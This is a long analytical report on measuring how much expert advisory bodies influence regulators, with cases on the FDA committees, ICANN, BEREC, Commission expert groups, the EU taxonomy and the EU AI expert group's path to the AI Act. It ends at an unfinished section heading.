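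Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may be persuaded by its advisers, that the advisers may be good at predicting its decisions, or that it may set up committees in a way that favours the decision it wants. The data fit all three explanations. The FDA approved drugs at about nine times the rate after a favourable vote, but a good drug would get both a favourable vote and a quick approval.

Chaudhry and colleagues partly tested whether the FDA picks advisers for their opinions. About half the votes in the meetings they studied came from temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for a particular meeting because of their expertise. If the FDA were choosing them for their opinions, they should side with its eventual decision more often than permanent members do. They did so in 87.5% of meetings, against 80.7% for permanent members, but a gap this size could easily be chance. The comparison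 also can't show whether the choice of permanent members is biased.

To calculate a shift rate, a researcher would need to know what FDA staff thought before the meeting. The agency normally publishes its reviewers' assessment in briefing papers beforehand, and these could serve as a rough substitute for the sealed record in the example of the 100 decisions. Daval et al. and Chaudhry et al. compared votes only with final actions.

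The wording of the question also affects the count. In three cases the FDA asked its advisers whether it should delay a decision until trial results arrived, and they said yes. It then approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib without waiting, against their advice. With pembrolizumab, for a type of breast cancer, it followed the advice and waited for the results before approving the new use, but a table of votes and outcomes would show an approval after a negative vote.

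### The questions the FDA stopped asking

The FDA referred far fewer decisions to its advisory committees as the 2010s went on. It had first referred 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, compared with 59% in 2011, 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021, according to a study by Daval and two colleagues cited in *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2022). Over the whole period, it referred 114 of 482 new drugs, or 24%, according to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022).

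The number of committee meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and by 2021 about 94% of newly approved drugs reached the market without a committee having discussed them. The agreement rate stayed fairly steady during this decline, so anyone tracking only that rate would have concluded that the regulator still respected its advisers.

The FDA has no published criteria for choosing which drugs to refer to a committee, so outsiders cannot tell which way its choices distort the results. Congress requires it either to refer a drug with a new active ingredient or to summarise in writing why it did not, but Daval and colleagues found that the reasons it gave were broad. The agency may be referring only the hard cases, or holding back drugs it fears a committee would vote against. The researchers also mention the cost of preparing meetings, greater reliance on internal reviews and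 disruption from the pandemic as possible influences.

One episode supports the less flattering explanation. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine for the general population. The agency authorised that dose a few months later without reconvening the committee. It cites its advisers when they agree with it, as it did when it authorised Covid-19 vaccines for children. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets this pattern as a way of gaining public legitimacy while avoiding outside scrutiny of controversial reversals, though the counts alone can't establish the agency's motives.

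The study of referrals also has a selection problem, because it includes only drugs the FDA approved. Of the 114 approved drugs that the FDA had referred to committees, the committees had supported 104 and opposed 10. Drugs that the FDA refused after a negative vote are missing, so these figures can't produce an agreement rate. The count of ten is also debatable, because it includes flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. Daval and colleagues later listed flibanserin among the drugs whose committee had voted against approval at a first meeting and in favour at a second.

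### Aduhelm

The FDA's best-known break with its advisers came in June 2021, when it approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm (aducanumab). Ten of the 11 committee members had voted against approval (Coalition for Healthcare Communication, *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*). Three advisers resigned over the decision, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who told the *New York Times* that it might be "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory.

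The FDA had used accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the surrogate was the removal of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brain. The committee had voted on whether the trials showed that the drug slowed patients' decline, but the FDA had not asked it to vote on the surrogate. The FDA could therefore maintain that it had decided a different question from the one its advisers answered.

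The FDA approved Aduhelm against its advisory committee's vote, but its response to the committee is unusually easy to trace. The agency approved drugs against a committee's vote about once a year between 2010 and 2021, and it normally says little about why. For Aduhelm, its drug centre added a "response and rebuttal" to the published medical review and went through the committee's concerns. Daval and his colleagues, quoted by Craven, called this a prototype for how the agency should handle such cases, and compared it to the way agencies answer public comments on a proposed rule.

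An agreement rate would give the committee no credit for Aduhelm, although its vote had consequences. The vote forced the FDA to defend its reasoning in public, and the staffs of two congressional committees later investigated the FDA's review of the drug. Aduhelm also prompted the research on referrals, which Kesselheim co-wrote. He therefore had a stake in the subject, but the figures come from public records that others can check.

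### Fewer votes and new advisers

After Aduhelm, the FDA's leadership questioned whether committees should vote on approval at all. In February 2023 Robert Califf, then the commissioner, told an industry meeting that the committees' purpose was "not to produce gladiator votes" and that full-time civil servants should decide on approvals, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. The newsletter itself wanted to keep the votes or expand them. Califf had a point, since advisers can explain in a discussion which risks worry them, and a vote reduces that to one word. But votes also let outsiders notice when the FDA disagrees with its advisers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* describes votes as a barometer of a committee's official position. Without them, a researcher would have to infer the committee's view from a transcript,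 and the FDA could more easily present a hostile discussion as a mixed one.

By late 2025 the concern had shifted to who was giving the advice. An academic interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2025) described ad hoc committees whose members appeared to have intellectual conflicts of interest on topics the administration favoured, and said there was a lot of uncertainty about whose advice counted.

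The clearest example came in July 2026, when an FDA panel met to consider easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA. Perrone (2026) reported on the choice of panellists in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides although there was little substantive evidence that they were safe or effective.

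If the FDA follows that recommendation, a future study will record another case of agreement. That agreement would be very weak evidence of the panel's influence, because the health secretary was already enthusiastic about peptides before the panel met. The narrow margin does suggest that the selection of members left room for dissent.

Other committees have continued more ordinary work, and in 2026 one met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for scientific members and consumer representatives to fill current and expected vacancies on its committees. The new members will affect how well researchers can compare later agreement rates with those for 2010 to 2021, when panels were chosen differently and worked under different leadership.

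### Governments advising ICANN

ICANN is the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and decides which new endings, such as .shop or .app, can exist. Governments advise its board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) but don't control the corporation. The board must respond formally to their advice. If the board decides against GAC advice, it must tell the committee and give reasons.

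Consensus advice is harder for ICANN's board to reject. BTW Media explains that ICANN's bylaws define it as advice the GAC approves by general agreement with no formal objection, and the GAC must state whether its advice has that status. Since 2016 the board has needed a majority of at least 60% to reject such advice, and must then try to find a solution both sides can accept. This gives the committee's members a reason to compromise, since a single formal objection prevents their advice from having consensus status. When they can't agree, the chair passes on the full range of views.

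ICANN also keeps a public register of the advice. ICANN's *GAC Advice Status* (2021) covers communiqués from April 2013 to June 2021 and gives the text of each piece of advice, the board's action and the date ICANN closed the matter. Each item passes through five phases, from receipt to closure. ICANN's *Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) Advice Status* (2024) lists 38 items of consensus advice that were open on 11 March 2024. Of these, 7 were newly received, the board was considering 12, ICANN was carrying out 16, and 3 were about to close.

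An outsider can follow a piece of advice through this register much more easily than through the files of an FDA committee, but there seems to be no published figure for the share of GAC advice the board has followed. The phases record how far ICANN has got with an item, so the number of closed items doesn't show how often the board agreed with the advice. To calculate the share, someone would have to read each entry and compare the board's action with what the governments had asked for.

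Timing would also cause problems. In June 2021 the GAC asked the board to keep a temporary ban on registering the acronyms of intergovernmental organisations until work on a permanent remedy had finished. Weinstein (2026) told the GAC's chair in *Status of GAC Advice in the Action Request Register (ARR)* on 29 May 2026 that ICANN considered 20 open items implemented and ready to close. Thirteen of them concerned protecting those organisations' names and acronyms. Under the one-year limit that suits drug approvals, much of this advice would probably have counted as ignored.

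The duty to answer does not guarantee that the board has thought about the advice. In 2013 the GAC objected by consensus to Amazon's application to run the .amazon domain, which South American governments opposed, and the board rejected the application the next year. An independent panel ruled in 2017 that the board had relied on the GAC's objection without checking for itself whether good public-policy reasons supported it. The board let the application proceed in 2019. The entry for .amazon in an agreement count would therefore depend on the year the researcher looked.

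### European telecoms regulators and the Commission

The EU's telecoms rules create something close to the sealed record that the FDA data lack. When a national telecoms regulator plans to impose obligations on a dominant company, it first notifies the European Commission. Under *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), the Commission can respond that it has serious doubts about whether the plan complies with EU law. This opens a two-month investigation that cannot be extended. BEREC, which brings together the national regulators, then gives an opinion on whether the doubts are justified. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion but can still reject it.

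The Commission has to put its position in writing before it receives BEREC's advice. In a Swedish case on the charges for connecting calls, the regulator notified the Commission of its plans on 18 November 2024. The Commission asked for more information twice and sent its letter of serious doubts on 18 December. Six days later, BEREC set up a working group to prepare an independent opinion (BEREC, 2025).

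BEREC often disagrees with the Commission. In March 2026, it concluded that the Commission's doubts about Romania's plans for wholesale access to local networks were not justified (BEREC, 2026). According to the law firm GVZH, it reached the same view in a Maltese case and found insufficient grounds for making the regulator withdraw or amend its plan. Earlier, though, BEREC, which is made up of national regulators, had mostly supported the Commission's doubts about a fellow regulator's plans, rejecting them in only four cases (BEREC, 2013).

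A researcher could estimate a shift rate by counting how often the Commission dropped its doubts after BEREC rejected them. The result would need some correction, because a doubt is less firm than a decision and the Commission would have dropped some without any opinion. A national regulator can also settle a case by changing its plan. Some opinions would be hard to code. In an Irish case, BEREC (2021) found the doubts partly justified, accepting the Commission's criticism of how the regulator had drawn a geographic market but disagreeing with most of the rest.

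The case records are public. BEREC's 2013 overview lists the Commission's doubts, BEREC's assessment and the outcome for each case. A total for all the cases since then is much harder to find. The European Commission has evaluated BEREC's work from 2019 to 2023, but on broader criteria, including effectiveness and efficiency, than whether the Commission followed BEREC's opinions.

### Counting recommendations that differ in importance

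A vote on a drug answers one question, but most advice on technology policy comes as a report with dozens of recommendations, some trivial and some ambitious. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, of the Constitution Unit at University College London, took these differences into account in *Selective Influence* (2011), a study of select committees in the British House of Commons. These committees of members of Parliament investigate government departments and publish recommendations, and the government is expected to reply within two months.

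Russell and Benton followed seven committees from 1997 to 2010. They graded each recommendation by how large a policy change it called for, and recorded whether the government accepted it. They checked separately whether the government had carried it out. This last step matters because a minister can welcome a proposal and do nothing, or refuse it and quietly adopt it later.

The government accepted around 40% of the recommendations, in full or in part, and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, much as requests for clarification did in Shapiro's study of American rules. Around a third of the recommendations for significant changes still succeeded.

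A 40% acceptance rate is about half the FDA's agreement rate, but the difference is weak evidence of which advisers have more influence. The government doesn't choose the members of select committees or their subjects, and a committee has little reason to recommend what a department is already doing. A 40% rate under those conditions could reflect more influence than an 88% rate for a panel whose members and questions the regulator chooses.

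Russell and Benton also interviewed people on both sides and concluded that counting recommendations misses much of what committees do. It misses, for example, cases where officials drop or improve a policy because they expect to have to defend it to a committee.

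## How much do the European Commission's expert groups shape its proposals?

The Commission's expert groups give researchers much less to count than the FDA's committees or the British select committees. Most decide without voting, many exist to exchange views or monitor national policy, and the Commission doesn't have to answer their advice. There seems to be no published agreement rate or shift rate for the system as a whole. Researchers have instead studied who sits on the groups, why officials consult them and what members think happened to their advice. In the policy areas they have examined, expert groups take part in most of the Commission's drafting, but it is much less clear how often the groups change a draft.

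### Who sits on the groups

The Commission's figure of 660 groups and 460 sub-groups comes from a public register that it opened in 2005. Before that, outsiders could hardly tell how many groups there were. Larsson, a political scientist at Stockholm University, tried to count them in an exploratory 2003 study for ESO, an independent commission attached to the Swedish finance ministry. He found 851 groups and 501 sub-groups, but warned that some were old groups under new names. Another 128 were officially active but had not met during the period he studied.

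The expert group system grew until about 2006 and then shrank. Julia Metz points out in *Die Expertengruppen der EU-Kommission und das Paradigma der Brüsseler Technokratie* (2013) that part of the change may be relabelling, because the Commission redefined "expert group" in 2005 and revised the definition in 2011.

The best record of the groups' membership dates from January 2007, when the number of groups was near its peak. In *Societal Inclusion in Expert Venues*, Gornitzka and Sverdrup (2015) recorded which kinds of organisation had a seat on each of the 1,236 groups then listed in the register.

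| Type of member | Groups with at least one | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry | 352 | 29% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 207 | 17% |
| Professional associations | 156 | 13% |
| Trade unions and employers' bodies | 146 | 12% |
| Consumer organisations | 96 | 8% |
| Any of these | 498 | 40% |

Officials from the member states far outnumber all of these, so the typical adviser is a civil servant rather than a professor or a lobbyist. In an earlier paper on nearly the same data, *Who are the experts?*, Gornitzka and Sverdrup (2008) concluded that the Commission's information was strongly biased towards people from national administrations.

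Officials and outside interests also tend to meet the Commission separately. Groups that included national ministries were less likely to include companies or consumer organisations, while companies, unions and campaigners often belonged to the same groups. The best predictor of whether a group included outside interests was the number of interest groups active in the field, but the full statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in membership.

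### How advice enters a draft

The department that wants advice controls most of the process. It writes the mandate and, according to internal guidelines that the European Commission gave the Ombudsman, may invite only the members whose expertise it needs for a given meeting. According to Larsson, it usually monitors the work closely by providing the chair or the secretariat. If the first meetings go in an unwanted direction, it can suspend the group and revive it at a better time.

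The department then writes the draft, using as much of the advice as it likes. The memorandum published with a proposal should describe how the Commission gathered and used expertise, but the Commission also draws on public consultations and its own studies and views. A mention of an expert group in a memorandum therefore shows that the group was one of several sources.

Groups of national officials can affect a draft without recommending anything. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council can block it but can't amend it. If officials from many member states object at an expert meeting, the Commission has good reason to change the text before adoption. Metz notes that some national officials on expert groups later sit on the Council's working groups, so expert meetings also let the Commission find out early how governments will react to a proposal. Gornitzka and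 Sverdrup argue that the heavy presence of national officials helps the Commission anticipate such reactions. If so, much of these groups' influence comes from what their members' governments could do later, and comparing an expert report with the final act would miss it.

### What officials use the groups for

Larsson found four main reasons why the Commission sets up expert groups. It may want to put an issue on the European agenda, prepare an initiative it has more or less decided on, or build support for that initiative. It may also want a "fig-leaf", a way to look active when outsiders demand action it is unwilling or unable to take. Larsson noted that even the agriculture department, which had plenty of staff, used expert groups, so a shortage of in-house knowledge can't be the whole explanation. His study was exploratory, and his examples don't show how common each reason is.

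The main study, Metz's 2015 book *The European Commission, Expert Groups, and the Policy Process*, comes closer to measuring how much the groups shape proposals. Metz combined register data and a network analysis with detailed studies of four groups in research policy. She then used the records of a Berlin research project that had traced how the Commission drafted 48 legislative proposals between 1999 and 2009. The proposals covered research and innovation, consumer policy, and the overlap between social policy and the internal market.

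The responsible departments had consulted expert groups on almost three quarters of the proposals. Metz sorted the uses into problem-solving, substantiating (both described earlier with Boswell's work) and consensus-building, in which opposing interests use a group to reach a deal. She counted the last two as political and found them just as common as problem-solving. Most departments used a group in several ways on the same proposal. They often needed technical knowledge at the start and support against opponents in Parliament and the Council towards the end.

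The timing of advice matters for measurement because early advice has a better chance of changing the draft, while the Commission has more reason to publicise late advice. Metz expects groups to have less influence on proposals when the Commission uses them to defend a settled position, because officials then have no real need for more input. Counting how often the Commission uses groups for each purpose doesn't test that expectation.

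About a quarter of the 48 proposals were drafted without expert groups, but these can't serve as a control group either, because departments chose when to consult and had different habits. The research department involved a series of groups on several of its initiatives, while the department for the information society, which handled much of the EU's digital policy, was more selective.

Scientists who sat on the groups give a more flattering account. *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?* (Rimkutė and Haverland, 2014) surveyed more than 100 of them who had helped prepare legislative proposals. The respondents mostly thought the Commission had used their knowledge to solve problems, and they saw little strategic use. Rimkutė and Haverland chose to ask scientists because they expected officials, who are supposed to use evidence to solve problems, to under-report strategic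 use.

Both findings may be right, because Metz looked at groups of every kind, including those made up of ministries and lobbyists, while the survey covered only scientists. A department that wants a deal between governments has little reason to ask scientists to negotiate it.

Scientists are badly placed to tell when the Commission is using their advice to justify a decision it has already made. Suppose a department privately decides to restrict a chemical, then asks a panel whether the chemical is dangerous. The panel says yes, and its findings appear in the proposal. A panel member could truthfully agree that scientific knowledge "was transferred into the legislative proposal", one of the statements Rimkutė and Haverland used in their survey to identify problem-solving, even though the panel had changed nothing. The survey is useful evidence of how advisers experience the process, but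 only weak evidence of what the Commission would have done without them.

### Does business dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates lobbying, has argued for almost 20 years that companies use the expert groups to write the rules that apply to them. In its 2007 briefing *Lobbying the European Union by Committee*, it complained that thousands of barely accountable committees drafted and adjusted EU law. It also helps run ALTER-EU, a coalition of more than 200 organisations that has campaigned for reform of the groups.

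In February 2017 Corporate Europe Observatory checked ten groups to see how the Commission was applying its new rules. Of the stakeholders it counted, 70% represented corporate interests, 13% non-governmental organisations and 2.5% trade unions. Corporate interests held more than half the seats on five of the groups, and 84% on a working group about the future of the car industry. Of 34 people whom the Commission had appointed as independent individuals, the researchers judged only 47% to be free of conflicts of interest.

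The researchers chose the ten groups mainly for their politically sensitive subjects, such as car emissions, tax avoidance and finance, and said that the sample was not comprehensive. The 70% figure therefore can't be extended to the whole system. It also can't be compared directly with Gornitzka and Sverdrup's 29%, which is the share of groups with at least one business member. In an invented group of 20 national officials, seven companies and three charities, companies would make up 70% of the stakeholders but only 23% of the members, and the group would count once towards the 29%.

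The Ombudsman asked the Commission to define balance in its expert groups and to require it. The Commission replied that public calls for applications give everyone the same opportunity, and that balance depends on who applies. It said quotas would often produce artificial groups that couldn't supply the expertise it needed. Its 2016 decision accordingly requires departments to aim for balance only "as far as possible". The Ombudsman agreed that balance didn't mean equal numbers, but regretted that the Commission still hadn't explained what it did mean.

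Corporate Europe Observatory responds that companies have far more money and staff for following and joining expert groups, so membership is unequal even when everyone has the same opportunity to apply. The two sides agree that if companies send in most of the applications, an open call will tend to produce a corporate majority without favouritism by the Commission, but they disagree about whether the Commission should correct for that.

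A corporate majority doesn't prove that companies got the rules they wanted. Gornitzka and Sverdrup warn that experts on a group do not necessarily become influential, and that their own data can't show any effect on policy. When a group works by consensus, a few determined members can hold up a text that the majority likes. When it votes, a simple majority is enough, so 70% of the seats would be decisive. Even then, the group has only adopted an opinion, which the department can ignore.

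Seats on expert groups may help the organisations that hold them. Logeart's comparison of lobbying organisations, described earlier, found that access to policymakers made success more likely. An expert group also gives its members an early view of the department's thinking, which they could use in lobbying elsewhere. Corporate Europe Observatory blames the imbalance in two car-industry groups for serious harm, but a count of seats can't support that conclusion.

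The High-Level Group on Sustainable Finance shows why the sample needs cautious interpretation. More than 80% of its members came from the financial industry. In its final report of January 2018, the group called for an official EU classification of green investments, and the Commission proposed a law four months later. Banks and fund managers may well have wanted the classification, since a common definition would protect them against accusations of misleading investors, but environmental organisations wanted it too.

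### What outsiders can see

In May 2014, Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, opened the inquiry that led to the current rules. She recommended that minutes normally set out the positions members had expressed, and that deliberations be confidential only in exceptional cases.

The Commission replied with its decision of 30 May 2016, which made the rules on expert groups binding on its departments for the first time. The decision requires minutes to be "meaningful and complete", which doesn't oblige anyone to record who said what. A group may deliberate in public if a simple majority of its members want to and the department agrees. The Commission kept meetings closed by default, arguing that experts contribute more freely in private.

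The European Ombudsman's *Request for Meeting and Documents into Strategic Inquiry OI/6/2014/NF* (2017), sent that April, marked both recommendations "Not implemented as requested". By November the Ombudsman had decided that the same rules, together with the way the Commission was applying them, complied with the spirit of what she had asked for, and she closed the inquiry. By then her staff had seen some examples of good minutes and a template that tells departments to record participants' positions. But the template is an instruction to staff, and the binding rule remains vaguer.

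The right of outvoted members to annex their reasons is clearer. These annexes are valuable to researchers because they show what the group considered and rejected. They are rare, since groups usually decide by consensus, and by 2017 members of only a few groups had used the right. The April assessment also pointed out that an annex shows disagreement about the finished text but not what members said in the meetings that led to it.

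The European Ombudsman returned to the subject seven years later in her *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups*, dated February 2025. In one example it gives, the minutes of a business group advising on Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme, leave out individual positions. She found that the Commission set no deadlines for publishing papers and didn't have to disclose when it withheld one. Users needed to know the group's name and the meeting date to find a document in the register. She suggested that the Commission fix these problems and publish its internal guidelines, but closed the case without a finding against it.

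Few groups have used the option to meet in public. The Commission has counted 178 meetings since December 2017 that the public could attend or watch online, or about 25 a year across more than 1,100 groups and sub-groups.

Even perfect minutes would not show what position the department held before the group met, because the publication rules cover the group's papers but not the department's internal drafts.

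### Gas, nuclear power and the green taxonomy

The classification the High-Level Group asked for became the EU taxonomy, a list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable. Companies and investment funds use it to report how green they are. Under the Taxonomy Regulation of 2020, an activity must contribute substantially to one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change, and do no significant harm to the other five. The Commission sets the technical criteria in delegated acts, and two advisory bodies published detailed advice on the criteria.

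The first, the Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance, worked from 2018 to 2020 and drew its members from finance, industry, universities and civil society. In its final report, the group recommended that electricity generation should count as sustainable only if it emitted less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its whole life cycle, including the extraction and transport of fuel. An ordinary gas-fired power station emits more than three times as much from its chimney alone. The group accepted that nuclear power had low emissions but said it couldn't settle whether long-lived waste caused significant harm. It advised leaving nuclear out for the time being and asking specialists to study the question.

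The first delegated act, adopted in June 2021, applied the 100-gram limit to several ways of generating power, including hydropower and geothermal energy. The regulation contains no such figure, so the expert group's report is the obvious source. Advice is rarely this easy to trace, and the match is reasonable evidence of influence, though Commission officials supported the group's work and an outsider can't tell who first proposed the number.

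The act left gas and nuclear power for later, as governments were divided over both. France and several other countries pressed the Commission to include nuclear power, and others wanted gas as a replacement for coal. On 31 December 2021, the Commission sent a draft covering both to national experts and to the Platform on Sustainable Finance, the second advisory body. Parliament and the Council had written the Platform into the regulation itself. (The Commission's internal guidelines have since told staff not to accept such provisions, because the Commission wants to decide for itself which advisory bodies it has.)

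The Platform had three weeks to reply. It rejected the draft as inconsistent with the regulation and published its reasons. On 2 February 2022, less than two weeks after the deadline, the Commission approved the act in principle.

| Activity | What the advisers said | What the Commission adopted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power | Keep the life-cycle limit of 100 grams per kilowatt-hour | The same limit, or a looser one for plants with a permit by the end of 2030 that replace dirtier ones: 270 grams of direct emissions per kilowatt-hour, or a yearly average of 550 kilograms per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years |
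| Nuclear power | Expert group: leave it out until specialists have studied the waste. Platform: the draft criteria do not ensure that new plants do no significant harm | Included, with conditions on waste disposal and safety |

The alternative limits for gas are much looser than they may look. They count only emissions at the plant, not methane leaking from wells and pipelines. Whether a plant meets the yearly limit also depends on how much it runs. A plant that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, three and a half times the advisers' figure, would meet the yearly limit if it ran at full power for no more than about 1,570 hours a year, or 18% of the time. The Commission required these plants to switch to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035. But it removed the draft's interim targets for that switch, so on this point the text moved further from the Platform's position after the consultation.

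The evidence that the advice on gas failed is strong, because the advisers gave a number, the Commission adopted a different one, and both documents are public. The Platform may still have prevented something worse, since its objections gave opponents in Parliament and in national governments arguments to use against the act. Testing that would require the Commission's internal drafts from before the end of 2021.

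The nuclear decision is harder to score. The Commission followed the Technical Expert Group's advice to order a further study, but it gave the job to the Joint Research Centre, its own scientific service. The centre reported in 2021 that it had found no science-based evidence that nuclear power did more harm than other technologies already in the taxonomy. Two other expert committees reviewed the report, and one had reservations about parts of it. When the Commission included nuclear power, it could therefore say that it had followed expert advice, and the Platform could say that the Commission had ignored it. Whether the decision counts as agreement depends on which experts the researcher includes, a selection effect that a count based on a single committee would miss.

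Parliament could have blocked the act on 6 July 2022, but only 278 members voted to object, short of the 353 needed, and 328 voted against objecting. Austria then challenged the act in court with arguments similar to the Platform's, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. The judges found that the Commission had stayed within its powers, which does not show whether its advisers were right.

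A simple count of adopted recommendations would probably make the taxonomy look like a success for expert advice. The Commission based most of the 2021 criteria on the Technical Expert Group's report. However, it postponed agriculture, and environmental organisations on the Platform accused it of weakening the criteria for forestry and bioenergy. Gas and nuclear power, which governments fought over hardest, would be only two entries in a long list.

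## What became of the recommendations of the High-Level Expert Group on AI?

The High-Level Expert Group on AI gave the European Commission two main pieces of advice in 2019, and five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, which covers many of the same subjects. Many of the group's ideas are easy to find in the Act, but it is much harder to tell whether the EU would have adopted a different law, or none, if the group had never met.

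### From a voluntary code to a binding law

In 2018 the Commission was resisting calls for a law on AI. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung give two reasons in *The European Union's AI Act*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was only just taking effect, and officials did not want to present it as outdated. The technology industry was also warning that new rules would push Europe further behind. The Commission instead asked experts for ethics guidelines that companies could follow voluntarily. Smuha coordinated the expert group until July 2019 and Yeung was a member, so they have inside knowledge but are not neutral observers.

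The European Commission called for applicants in March 2018 and appointed 52 members in June. The group published draft guidelines that December and received more than 500 comments. It presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines define "trustworthy AI" as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements that AI systems should meet.

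On 26 June 2019 the group published 33 policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and national governments (summarised by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, 2019). The group also asked outside organisations to try out the checklist attached to the guidelines. The European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, and the group finished its work in July 2020 with a revised checklist and a paper on three sectors.

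In February 2020, five months before the group finished its work, the Commission changed course and published a white paper proposing binding requirements for "high-risk" AI. It proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a French doctoral thesis, describes the steps that followed. The Council of the EU settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the act on 13 June 2024.

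### A divided group

The Commission's digital department chose the members. In *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, Palladino counts 19 people appointed as individuals, 30 representing organisations, two from public bodies and one speaking for small digital companies. About half came from industry, including employees of Google, IBM and Airbus. Critics objected to industry's share and to the Commission's request for voluntary guidelines when it could have asked about binding rules.

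Palladino also looked at what the members already believed by coding public texts by 40 of them. Where possible, these texts dated from before the group existed, and some were papers from the organisations the members represented. Twenty-eight had written that AI brings both potential and risks, 23 had called for transparency and 21 for privacy and data protection. Some had written or signed sets of AI principles together. Palladino concludes that the group formed an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs and a shared policy goal.

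The same data suggest a selection effect. The Commission could have predicted much of the guidelines from the members' earlier publications, so it may have received the advice it expected. It could not have been as sure of their advice on whether to regulate, because members from business warned against heavy-handed rules while those from civil society wanted specific legislation.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, made the dispute public ten days after the guidelines came out, in an article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* titled "Ethics Washing Made in Europe". Ethics washing means using ethical language to look responsible and put off binding rules. Metzinger had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, industry members insisted on removing the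 term "red lines". The published guidelines contain a softer list of "critical concerns" that covers both subjects. Outsiders can't check why the wording changed, because the Commission never released transcripts of the meetings.

In its June recommendations, the group revived the idea and asked governments to define red lines with stakeholders. Metzinger and another member, Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now, still condemned the report. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) complained that much of it only recommended further study. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* acknowledged some progress but asked for concrete policies instead of the promotion of "trustworthy AI". Three other members, the founders of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, said in ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations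 for Trustworthy AI* that they were proud of the result.

### Where the seven requirements landed

The table compares the seven requirements with the AI Act as adopted in 2024. In 2025 the Commission proposed changes that would loosen parts of the Act.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Binding provisions | What stayed voluntary or fell away |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system. Article 27: some users of AI must assess its impact on fundamental rights | The impact assessment, for most private companies |
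| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9: risk management | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and management of training data | Privacy itself, which the GDPR already covered |
| Transparency | Article 12: automatic logs. Article 13: information for organisations using the system. Article 50: telling people that they are dealing with AI | A general duty to make systems explainable to the public |
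| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checking data for bias. Article 16: accessibility for disabled people | Diverse development teams and stakeholder participation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Annex XI: developers of general-purpose models must document energy use | Almost all duties to reduce environmental harm |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 17: documentation and quality management. Article 73: reporting serious incidents. Article 85: complaints to authorities | A right to compensation |

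Four of the group's seven requirements (human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency) have their own articles in the AI Act. Counting adopted requirements would therefore give a score of four out of seven, or six or seven with credit for partial adoption. Both figures would exaggerate how much of the advice became binding, because the group wrote its requirements for all AI systems, whereas Articles 9 to 15 apply only to those the act classifies as high-risk. For other systems, Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct and suggests that these draw on the EU's ethics guidelines.

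In *Recital 27* of the act's preamble, lawmakers credit the group with seven "non-binding ethical principles", describe each in a sentence, and encourage companies and standards bodies to take them into account. A recital explains a law but does not create duties. Parliament's 2023 position included a new Article 4a, which would have required everyone covered by the act to make their "best efforts" to follow six of the seven principles. Negotiators dropped that article, and the principles ended up in the recital.

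The recommendation on environmental well-being was weakened the most. In 2021 the Commission left it out of the binding requirements for high-risk systems. Parliament proposed an amendment requiring these systems to be able to record their energy consumption, but it was dropped in negotiations. The final act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy use, with an exemption for some open-source models. It also requires the Commission to request standards on saving energy and other resources. Neither provision limits how much energy a system may use.

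The act reflects the societal half of the same requirement somewhat better. It classifies systems meant to influence elections as high-risk and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks to society as a whole. But the rules on general-purpose models date from the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models a political issue and two years after the group had dissolved.

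An article whose title matches a recommendation can still contain less than the group asked for. Gornet observes that the AI Act reduces fairness to data quality and bias reduction, while the group's guidelines also covered accessibility and the participation of affected people. The act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Gornet compiled a database of fairness standards and found them so general that they resembled ethics charters. A company that follows such a standard may have to do little more than the voluntary guidelines already recommended.

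### What happened to four of the recommendations

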